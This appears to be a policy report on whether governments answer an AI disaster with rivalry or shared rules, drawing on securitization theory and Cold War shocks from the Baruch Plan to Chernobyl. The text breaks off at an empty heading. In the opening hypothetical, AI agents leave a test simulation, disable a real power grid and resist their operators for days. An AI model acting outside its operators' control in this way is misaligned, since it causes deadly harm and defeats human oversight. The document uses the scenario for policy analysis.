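# How states would respond to an AI disaster, and whether blame on a rival state would change the response

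## What a shock, an attribution and a nationalized response are

An AI shock is a sudden, visible event involving artificial intelligence that governments treat as evidence of a serious danger. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a shock would act as a warning shot, revealing a larger future danger without causing a global catastrophe, and that frightened governments would then agree on limits. But governments might instead treat the disaster as the work of a rival, or as proof of what a rival could do, and race harder to develop AI. Which outcome is more likely probably depends in part on what investigators say about the cause.

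### One power failure, three causes

Suppose the electricity fails across several countries in central Europe one January and takes a week to come back. Hospital generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop, and several hundred people die, most from cold. Within days, engineers establish that AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction) got into the grid operators' control systems and sent the commands that disconnected the lines.

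In one version, investigators trace the agents to a system that a rival state's armed forces built and ran. Ministers call the disaster an attack and discuss sanctions, retaliation and a bigger budget for military AI at home.

In another version, the agents came from a company's laboratory. Its engineers were testing them on a simulated grid but had left the simulation connected to the internet, and the agents carried on with their task on real equipment. That is a laboratory accident, which is harm that a developer did not intend from an AI system under development or test. If the engineers also spent several days failing to stop the agents, it is also a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it. The obvious subject for ministers is then how laboratories test such systems, in the rival state as much as in their own.

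In another scenario, nobody ever finds out who caused the disaster. The AI agents ran on rented servers in a dozen countries, the logs are gone, and intelligence agencies still disagree a year later. Governments can then leave the disaster unattributed or blame whoever they already suspected.

The damage is the same in every case, but the kind of response may change. In a nationalized response, a state treats another state as the threat, seeks to protect its own nation, and relies on competition, retaliation or denial (preventing an adversary from obtaining something, as with export controls on computer chips). In a humanity-level response, a state treats the technology or hazard as the threat, seeks to protect everyone, and relies on mutual restraint or shared rules.

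### What an attribution contains

Attribution is the finding that would tell those versions apart. It combines the answers to three separate questions: which system caused the event, who is responsible for it, and whether anyone intended it. Investigators can identify the system from server logs, account records and the developer's own files, sometimes within days. Establishing responsibility requires evidence of who paid for the accounts, who gave the orders, and whether those people worked for a state. Intent is usually the hardest to establish. Without a defector or an intercepted message, investigators have to infer it from the instructions the operators gave the system and from what the operators did after the power failed.

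The answers can support different accounts of who is to blame. For example, a rival state's spies might open accounts with an American AI company under false names and direct its model to secretly map grid operators' networks for later use. While looking for a way further in, the agents might run a command that trips the lines and causes a deadly blackout. The system would be American. The rival's intelligence service would be chiefly responsible, although lawyers for the bereaved would also question the company's failure to notice. The spies would have intended the break-in but not the blackout. An American senator could truthfully say that a hostile state had caused the deaths, and a European regulator could say the same of an American product. The rival's foreign ministry, if it admitted any involvement, could truthfully say that it had not attacked anyone's power supply.

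The opposite confusion is also possible. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a criminal in Ohio with no link to Beijing could use "Chinese AI" to black out a city. International law separates these questions more clearly than headlines do. The articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, hold a state responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. An accident at a private laboratory is not attributed to a government merely because the laboratory is in its territory, though the government may still have to explain why it failed to prevent the harm.

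### How an event becomes a matter of security

Even when attribution is complete, governments still have to choose how to respond, and the size of a harm poorly predicts the size of the response. Road crashes kill many more Americans every year than the attacks of September 11, 2001 did, but no president has claimed wartime powers to deal with them.

Securitization theory tries to explain the gap. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver began it in the late 1980s, and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). To securitize something is to present it as a threat to survival and persuade an audience to accept extraordinary measures against it. The referent object is the thing said to need protection, such as a nation, a currency, a religion or the human species. If a minister declares an emergency but parliament and the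 public don't accept it, the minister has made only what the book calls a securitizing move.

The theory treats saying "security" as an act, just as saying "I promise" is an act. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a student introduction, quotes the 1998 book's comparison with "betting, giving a promise, naming a ship". Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) explains that when a state's representative calls a development a security matter, the representative claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver was wary of this because those in power can use the claim to take control of an issue, leaving opponents in a game whose rules the other side can change at will.

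A securitized threat may be real or invented, and a real threat may never be securitized. In *Emergency measures*, McDonald (2024) compared terrorism and climate change in countries that led the "war on terror". Their governments justified and used exceptional measures against terrorism but did neither for climate change. This fits the suspicion that having an enemy to blame makes such measures easier to justify and use, but the comparison cannot isolate that effect because the two problems differ in many other ways, including speed.

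Wæver's essay gives a stronger reason for that suspicion. It argues that the idea of security developed around states that threaten one another, and that it still suggests attack and defence, with the state in the leading role. Wæver even denied that "international security" exists as a concept in its own right. The essay also draws on Buzan's explanation that military threats outranked all others for so long because they came "very swiftly" and brought "a sense of outrage at unfair play". The invented blackout is swift in every version, but only an attack by the rival would reliably provoke that outrage. An accident may produce anger at carelessness, particularly if the careless laboratory is foreign, and a blackout without a culprit produces anger with no clear target.

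Buzan and Wæver's school had long held that most securitization happens between states and similar groups, because such groups easily cast each other as threats and because speakers struggle to find an audience for anything larger or smaller. Their *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) added the concept of macrosecuritization, which is securitization with a referent object larger than a state. In what follows that object is humanity, but the article's own examples were more mixed: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. In two of those four, the speakers claimed to defend a whole way of life, open in principle to everyone, but still had a human enemy in view, so a large referent object does not guarantee a humanity-level response.

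### Sears on why humanity usually loses

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, built the fullest theory of when macrosecuritization works. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy centred on protecting humankind from human-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to extinction. In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, usually dated to 2023, he then examined why states so rarely adopt such a policy.

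The explanation starts from the absence of a world government. Nobody has both the authority to declare an emergency on behalf of humanity and the means to act on it, so the great powers must decide together. Within each of them, some people see the danger as a threat to everyone that requires common measures, while others worry about what a rival might do with it and want to stay ahead. Sears named three conditions that determine which view prevails: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much influence the domestic groups promoting each view have over the officials who must accept it, and what political leaders believe about the threat. The great powers can reach a consensus and act if the common-danger view prevails in the governments whose agreement is needed. If the national view prevails, they fear each other more than they fear the danger, and macrosecuritization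 fails.

Sears applied this to ten cases and counts four as full or partial successes: nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the planet) and the ozone hole. The other six are the international control of atomic energy (which the wartime allies discussed but never achieved), the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and artificial intelligence. The dissertation examines three cases at length: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. Sears defended it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its evidence on AI comes from a period when few heads of government gave the subject much thought.

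Sears's scoring is open to argument because it depends on whether a response was "sufficient". Sears counted a case as a failure if someone with a fair claim to speak on the matter presented it as an existential threat and offered a way out, but did not move states to do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev, 2024) finds that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with two of Sears's four successes. Nuclear winter looks like the most doubtful success, since the United States and the Soviet Union had several other reasons to cut their arsenals at the end of the 1980s.

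The theory also risks circularity. If the only evidence of a great-power consensus is that the great powers acted together, consensus cannot explain why they did. The theory needs evidence of what leaders said and believed before they acted, which the long case studies are more likely to provide than the list of ten.

Timing may matter as well as rivalry. *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, applies the Collingridge dilemma to atomic weapons. People cannot agree on how dangerous a technology is when it is new, and by the time they can, so much depends on it that it is too hard to remove. Harry Truman was only half persuaded that atomic weapons threatened everyone, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. On this view, rivalry was harmful early on, while people still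 disagreed about the danger.

The larger gap for this report is that Sears did not set out to study blame. None of the ten cases began with a disaster that one great power blamed on another. The theory can be extended fairly easily, because an attribution can change leaders' beliefs about a threat and give one domestic group or another an argument. The extended theory predicts that tracing a disaster to a rival should favour the national story, while tracing it to an accident should give the common-danger story a better chance. This is only a prediction, and an existing rivalry could be strong enough to produce the national story whatever the investigators find.

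### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that a humanity-level response is plainly better than a nationalized one. They were responding to Sears's 2020 article, but most of their argument also applies to the dissertation. Humanity cannot speak for itself, they argue, so someone has to speak for it, and whoever does will have their own interests. Treating eight billion people as one endangered population also hides that some countries produce much more of the risk and others are much more exposed to it. They add that past appeals to humanity and civilization have often come with violence against people the speakers left out.

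Hobson and Corry's other complaint concerns the difference between a threat, which looms and has a direct cause, and a risk, which is a condition that makes some later harm possible. Emergency powers against a threat can lapse when it passes, but those against a risk have no natural end. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which leads to a case for surveillance of the whole planet. They fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

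In an AI version, the two or three countries with the most advanced laboratories announce after the blackout that, for everyone's safety, nobody else may train large models.

Sears died in a fire in March 2023, before the criticism appeared, so any reply has to come from work that already existed. The theory starts from the unequal power of a few states and concerns how they will use it, so it doesn't assume that humanity speaks with a single voice. Under a nationalized response, the same few states remain in charge but use their power against each other, and everyone else is exposed to the harm. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that national security also has survival as its core aim and defeats itself if it helps to bring civilization down. Someone who wants to protect only a nation therefore has reason to care about civilization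 as well.

That is a good answer to anyone who would give up on humanity-level responses altogether. It is a weaker answer to a country that is no longer allowed to train models, because such measures differ in whom they bind. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids the same weapons to the United States and Russia as to Fiji. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and forbids them to the rest. Sears's list of successes includes both kinds of agreement, but Hobson and Corry's objection is much stronger against the second.

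### Why a shock can change policy at all

Most dangers never become the subject of competing stories, because officials are busy with other things. According to the 2026 article on lock-in, people tend to neglect rare catastrophes, partly because few of them have lived through one. A shock can give them that experience. Most of the literature on how shocks then affect governments is about US domestic politics.

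John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often years before anybody wants them. The political stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organized interests. Major change becomes possible when the streams join in a policy window, a short period when a problem has attention, a solution is ready and the politics are favourable. People with a favourite proposal wait for such a window and attach the proposal to whatever problem has just come up. A disaster can therefore open a policy window without determining which proposal is adopted.

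Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997) and later work, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater harm to come, strikes a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. Such events had very uneven effects on policy. Earthquakes tended to change American policy more than hurricanes did, in good part because seismologists and engineers formed an organized community that had a policy programme ready after each earthquake. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of many years in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

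This is harder to apply to AI and to relations between states for two reasons. First, a company or an intelligence agency may know about an AI incident for weeks before the public does, and can use that time to decide how to describe it. Second, an international agreement needs windows open in at least two capitals at once, with the same proposal ready in both. A president can sign sanctions or tighten export controls in an afternoon, using existing laws and offices, while shared rules need a counterpart who is willing to talk. Other things being equal, this should make a nationalized response more likely after almost any shock, unless somebody has already drafted and discussed the shared rules.

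### A test for actual cases

According to E-International Relations, the basic questions of securitization are security for whom, from what, and by whom. Three closely related questions are more useful for comparing responses to actual disasters: what threat governments named, what they set out to protect, and what they did. The two kinds of response to the blackout would look roughly like this.

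| | Nationalized response | Humanity-level response |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat named** | The rival state | AI agents able to disable a grid, whoever runs them |
| **Referent object** | The nation and its allies | Everyone, the rival's citizens among them |
| **Measures taken** | Sanctions, retaliation, export controls, a larger military AI programme | Common testing rules, mutual inspection, a joint ban on such agents in grid controls |

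Real responses will often mix the columns. A leader may speak of a danger to all mankind and then restrict chip exports to one country. Where words and measures conflict, the measures deserve more weight because they require more of a government than speeches do. It also matters whether the measures restrain the governments that adopt them or only other people, which is a practical version of Hobson and Corry's worry. Some responses belong in neither column, since a government can hold an inquiry, publish its report and change nothing.

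## Cold War shocks before Chernobyl, 1945 to 1984

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, less than a year after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the wartime allies discussed putting atomic energy under common control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Franklin Roosevelt in the summer of 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks. In March 1946 a group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, drew up a detailed plan for the State Department. They thought inspection alone was too weak, so they proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could feed a weapons programme. The agency would spread the plants across several countries so that no state would have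 a large lead if the arrangement collapsed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, says there is every sign that the proposal was serious.

Harry Truman then gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch's plan would impose "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" on violators, abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters, and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue.

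In a speech on 14 June 1946, which Lewis-Jones quotes, Baruch offered the delegates "a choice between the quick and the dead". Five days later Andrei Gromyko made a Soviet counter-proposal to destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months of a treaty taking effect. It would keep the veto and leave each state to punish violations under its own laws. Both governments said they spoke for humanity, but each asked the other to take the risk first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Moscow.

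The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other more than they feared the bomb, as Sears's theory would predict, and the evidence predates the vote. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Hiroshima had frightened Soviet leaders too, but they saw the bomb as a rival's new capability and sped up their own project.

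Zaidi and Dafoe also describe an obstacle that had less to do with belief. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet mines and factories to espionage and perhaps to a preventive attack. Even if both governments had feared the bomb more than each other, they could still have failed to agree on who should be exposed first, and for how long.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* is more useful for explaining why no later government undid the failure. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, though a war that eventually came would be far worse. The risk in any one year looks tolerable. Today's leaders and voters get most of the benefit, while other countries and later generations bear most of the expected harm, so each generation is tempted to leave the problem to the next. If that is right, governments already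 relied on nuclear weapons by the time of every shock after the late 1940s that was supposed to make them fear those weapons.

Uchaev points to a deeper conflict between the claim that humanity's time may run out and a system of sovereign states that assumes an indefinite future. That may help explain why nobody abolished the bomb. But the state system was much the same in 1949 as in 1963, so it cannot explain why states responded to one shock by building a bigger bomb and to another by signing a treaty.

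### The Soviet test and Sputnik

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. Burr (2009) uses declassified American papers to reconstruct how Washington found out. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The detection network's 111 earlier alerts had all had natural causes. On 9 September the director of central intelligence gave Truman a cautious report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific. More planes went up, the British sampled the air north of Scotland, and the Navy found fission products in rainwater. By 19 September Air Force analysts had concluded that someone had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August, and a panel that included Oppenheimer agreed.

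The main surprise was the date. As late as 20 September, a CIA paper gave mid-1953 as the most probable time for a first Soviet test.

Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. He said that other countries had always been expected to develop the bomb, and drew only one policy conclusion, that the world needed "truly effective enforceable international control of atomic energy" (Truman Library, 1949). Judged by its wording alone, his statement belongs with the humanity-level responses. Moscow replied with an evasive statement that mentioned blasting work on construction sites and implied that the Soviet Union had possessed the bomb since 1947. According to Burr, Soviet leaders had wanted secrecy to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own programme.

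American support for a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times more powerful than the weapons of 1945, grew after the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had long wanted to build one, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* finds little support for it before the test. Truman apparently first heard of it in early October 1949. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed for a crash programme. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* warned the president that the committee was about to act and that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project".

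The opponents were just as influential. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949), the government's senior scientific advisers on atomic energy, recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its existence would be an intolerable threat to the future of the human race. If the Soviet Union built one and used it, they argued, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite all nations to pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because existing methods would probably detect another country's test. Those methods had just detected debris over the Pacific from the first Soviet atomic test.

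The same report called for intensified work on battlefield atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to make more bomb material. Because these advisers wanted more atomic weapons even as they asked Truman to forgo the hydrogen bomb, their defeat is more telling than if they had been pacifists. Three of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission sided with them. Their opponents argued that the Soviet Union might build the hydrogen bomb first. One official paper in the State Department's records lists the military advantages and concludes that they "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections.

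On 31 January 1950, Truman decided to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. According to a later account by Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, the president asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that the United States then had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. In his public statement, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Truman justified the work as necessary for "our country" to defend itself against "any possible aggressor". The same day, he ordered a review of strategy in light of Soviet capabilities. The review became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which called in April for massive rearmament.

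Between September and January, the danger that officials named changed from atomic energy to the Soviet Union, and what they wanted to protect changed from the world to the country. The side that saw atomic energy as a danger to all humanity had respected advocates and a workable first step, but it lost to people who could say that a rival would not wait.

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, produced a similar response in October 1957, although this time Moscow had said in advance that it would launch a satellite, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear it. The satellite harmed nobody, but its rocket alarmed Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead across an ocean. Dwight Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions at all, and the Pentagon's second-ranking official privately thought that the Russians had done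 the United States a favour by establishing that satellites could pass over other countries freely. Congress, the press and the armed services were more worried. Within a year the United States had a new defence research agency, a civilian space agency (NASA), a law that funded science and language teaching in the name of national defence, and larger missile programmes. Many politicians also believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it did not exist.

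People have this episode in mind when they speak of an AI "Sputnik moment", but the American response was not only competitive. Eisenhower responded partly by bringing scientific advisers into the White House, and some of them favoured a halt to nuclear testing. In January 1958 the National Security Council began a study of whether a halt was feasible. The working group, whose report the State Department has published, could not agree whether stopping would help or hurt the United States militarily. The Pentagon alone would probably have been more hostile to a halt.

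### Castle Bravo and the Cuban missile crisis

The case for a halt had come mainly from an American accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was fifteen megatons instead of the expected six or so, because the bomb's designers had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls, and the Navy took about two days to evacuate more than 200 islanders. Ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the zone that Washington had declared dangerous. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

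Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, wrongly said that the boat must have been inside the danger zone. The Commission exploded five more bombs in the same series by the middle of May. In January 1955 the American government paid Japan two million dollars without accepting legal liability.

But the United States could not control the evidence. The fishermen were in Japanese hospitals, Japanese chemists had the ash, and radioactive tuna was turning up in the markets. Within five weeks, Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill" in testing. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and in late 1955 the United Nations set up a scientific committee on radiation. Soviet diplomats exploited American embarrassment, but Soviet bombs also produced fallout, so the campaign soon turned against testing by any country.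 It sought to protect the general public, since fallout could reach anyone who drank milk.

Agreement took another nine years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, as did the United States, and the following month the Soviets exploded the largest bomb in history. After Bravo, governments had a reason to stop testing and a public that wanted them to, but this was not enough to overcome their old dispute about inspection.

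The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, usually remembered as the scare that led the superpowers to cooperate, began with weapons that one rival deliberately placed and denied, rather than with a common danger. American spy planes photographed nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was secretly installing in Cuba, and on 18 October Gromyko, by now foreign minister, assured John Kennedy that Soviet help was only for Cuba's defence. Kennedy first responded with a naval blockade and a public threat of full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any missile launched from the island.

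Over the next few days, both leaders saw how easily they could lose control of the crisis. Nikita Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took most of twelve hours to reach Washington in full. On 27 October a Soviet battery shot down an American plane over Cuba without Moscow's authority, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

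The Cuban missile crisis led directly to the hotline. American officials and outside specialists had suggested such a link before the crisis, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a teleprinter circuit between Washington and Moscow. The hotline addressed the danger of misunderstanding, and it helped both sides equally without requiring either to give up a weapon.

Efforts to ban nuclear tests began before the Cuban missile crisis. In the winter after the crisis, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year on its territory, but the United States wanted at least seven. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Each side could already detect explosions in the air from outside the other's borders, as an American weather plane had done with a Soviet test in 1949. In August 1963 the United States,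 Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Bravo was the reason that treaty dealt with atmospheric testing and had much of its public support, while the Cuban crisis probably made the leaders willing to finish it. The crisis's effect is hard to judge more precisely, because a test ban was already under discussion and Khrushchev also wanted an agreement because of his worsening quarrel with China. The treaty succeeded as a health measure but was modest as arms control. Both superpowers carried out more tests after signing than before, nearly all of them underground, and the Soviet stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. France and China refused to sign because they still wanted to test in the atmosphere. The treaty did restrain testing, but its limits were easiest to accept for countries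 that had already learned what they needed from atmospheric tests.

### Sverdlovsk and flight 007

The 1979 anthrax leak in the Soviet Union, unlike Bravo or Cuba, shows what happens when a rival causes deaths and then lies about them. That April, a military biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, apparently because workers had removed a filter and not replaced it. At least 66 people died, nearly all of them downwind. The release was an accident, but the weapons programme behind it violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed.

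Reports reached the West through émigrés. In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation and made its suspicions public. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They repeated this explanation for years, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented it in the United States with slides and autopsy findings. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Richard Nixon to give up American biological weapons, found it plausible. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues then went to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and showed in *Science* in 1994 that these locations lay along a narrow band matching the wind direction on a single day.

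The convention survived, but the shock did little to strengthen it. It had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but none did. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information each year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many never sent any. Negotiations on verification began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. According to Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the Soviet programme who later defected, Moscow had meanwhile moved its anthrax production to Kazakhstan and expanded it. In Washington the episode strengthened the position of those who thought the Soviet Union cheated on treaties, and spending on biological defence rose severalfold in the 1980s.

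The accusation also came less than three months after the invasion of Afghanistan. American officials had good reason to suspect the worst, and their suspicions were close to the truth. But they would probably have been just as suspicious of an innocent outbreak.

The evidence emerged much faster after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin on 1 September 1983, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed far off course and crossed Soviet territory. Soviet statements at first left out the shooting. But Japan and the United States had recorded the fighter pilot's radio messages, and the American delegation played them to the Security Council on 6 September. That day the Soviet government admitted its fighter had stopped the flight and said the airliner had been spying.

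Ronald Reagan called the Soviet shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983 a crime against humanity and a case of "the Soviet Union against the world". By naming a rival as the threat and everyone as the victim, he used the language of humanity to serve one side of the Cold War, as Hobson and Corry fear will happen. Reagan was also more certain about Soviet intent than the evidence allowed. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1986 that American Air Force intelligence had concluded soon after the attack that the Soviet commanders probably did not know their target was an airliner.

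The measures were much milder than the speech. Several countries suspended flights to and from the Soviet Union for some weeks, and Reagan closed the offices of the Soviet airline Aeroflot but did not break off arms talks. The Soviet Union vetoed a critical resolution in the Security Council, but it had no veto in the UN's civil aviation agency, which went ahead with an investigation. In May 1984 the agency's assembly unanimously adopted an amendment to the main aviation treaty, requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It took until 1998 for enough governments to ratify it. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to connect their air traffic controllers across the North Pacific.

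In his 1990 memoir, Reagan drew a very different lesson from the one in the speech. He wrote that if Soviet pilots could mistake an airliner for a military plane, an officer near a nuclear button could make a worse mistake, and that the incident had shown how much the world needed arms control. People often tidy up their past thinking in memoirs, but his account suggests that a leader can see the same event as both an enemy's crime and a warning about a danger both sides share, and may take longer to reach the second view.

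### Capability, intent and admission

Setting the shocks side by side makes it easier to see which features mattered.

| Shock | What happened | Intended? | Admitted? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet test, 1949** | New capability | Yes | Evaded | Hydrogen bomb, rearmament |
| **Sputnik, 1957** | New capability | Yes | Advertised | Missiles, space and education programmes |
| **Castle Bravo, 1954** | Accident in a weapons test | The test, not the fallout | In part | Pressure for the 1963 test ban |
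| **Cuba, 1962** | Capability, then near-war | The missiles, not the near-war | Denied, then admitted | Blockade, then hotline and test ban |
| **Sverdlovsk, 1979** | Accident at a forbidden plant | No | Denied until 1992 | Accusations, weak data exchange |
| **Flight 007, 1983** | Airliner shot down | The shooting, perhaps not the target | After five days | Condemnation, then a shared rule |

When Americans learned of a new Soviet capability, it made little difference whether Moscow had been open about it. Moscow hid its first atomic bomb test and publicized Sputnik, and Americans responded to both by expanding their own programs, because they feared what the Soviet Union could now do. For the same reason, an AI system that showed a rival to be far ahead would probably set off a race even if nobody was hurt and the rival was entirely open about it.

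Responses to accidents are harder to predict. Bravo and Sverdlovsk were both mishaps in weapons programmes, and officials misled the public about both. The Bravo fallout came from tests that every nuclear power was carrying out openly, so each could offer to limit its own tests in return for limits on the others'. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from work that the United States had renounced ten years earlier. American officials cared much less about the carelessness than about the discovery that the Soviet Union was doing this work at all. A laboratory accident in a rival's secret AI programme could well have the same effect, with other states forgiving the harm as a mistake but treating the programme as proof of bad faith.

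Intent affected the outcome less than one might expect. Reagan condemned the shooting of flight 007 before anyone could have known what the pilot and the commanders believed. The rule of 1984 binds every government, regardless of whether the Soviet government had meant to kill civilians. The aviation agency already had members, procedures and a treaty to amend, while the Biological Weapons Convention had almost no institutional machinery. That difference may explain the different results at least as well as the thirteen years of denial do.

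Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, because three yes-or-no features make eight combinations and some of the cases do not fit a plain yes or no. Cuba counts as a shared danger largely because of how it ended; on 22 October 1962 it looked like Sputnik on a larger scale. The cases also influenced one another, since the 1963 treaty drew on both Bravo and Cuba. All six involve the same two rivals, in better and worse periods, so the state of relations might explain much of the pattern. They are also all famous, so shocks that changed nothing are missing from the list.

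Zaidi and Dafoe face the same difficulty with the Baruch Plan, which they treat as close to a single observation, and they recommend studying how people reasoned instead of relying on the outcome. By that standard, the months between September 1949 and January 1950 provide the best evidence in the set, because dated documents record the arguments on both sides. They show that fear of a competitor prevailed over a well-argued case for restraint. In every case, though, governments soon had a culprit, or at least a suspect, so none can show how rivals respond to a disaster that nobody can trace.

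## Chernobyl and the ozone hole, 1985 to 1990

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 is the closest historical match for an accident in a rival's AI laboratory. The plant was civilian, nobody intended the harm, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only after Sweden detected the fallout. Western governments blamed Moscow, but five months after the accident both sides in the Cold War agreed on two treaties. The ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985, is a useful comparison because nobody could blame a rival for it.

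### Detection at Forsmark

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test in the early hours of 26 April and burned for days. The Soviet leadership did not at first know how bad it was. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents, includes the first official report to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. According to that report, firefighters had put out the fire by 3.30 a.m., staff were cooling the core, and the nearby town of Pripyat did not need to be evacuated. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, later recalled being told by telephone at five that morning that the reactor was intact. He and his colleagues did not realize until the evening that it had exploded. Buses evacuated Pripyat on 27 April, but the government still did not warn other countries.

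On the morning of 28 April, radioactivity on workers' shoes set off the radiation monitors at the gates of the Forsmark power station, north of Stockholm. Officials first thought that Forsmark itself was leaking, according to the Swedish geological survey's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, and managers sent away everyone they did not need to run the plant safely.

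The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how quickly that theory was disproved. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. and soon learned of raised readings at a research centre some 200 kilometres down the coast, and then in Finland and Denmark. At 12.15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran air samplers to check that other countries obeyed bans on nuclear tests. Its scientists could tell from the mixture of radioactive elements on the latest Stockholm filter that a reactor had failed. Wind records pointed to the western Soviet Union, and by about one o'clock the scientists had a list of five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. That afternoon, fighter jets collected more samples over the Baltic, partly to rule out a falling satellite with a reactor on board.

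Sweden identified the country in about three hours, using equipment it had built to detect arms control violations. The rest of the attribution was easy, because the Soviet state owned all five sites and nobody thought it had wanted a reactor to explode. The CIA first heard of the accident from Sweden, according to an internal memorandum summarized in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya 2020), a second volume of documents.

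### Blame for secrecy and for design

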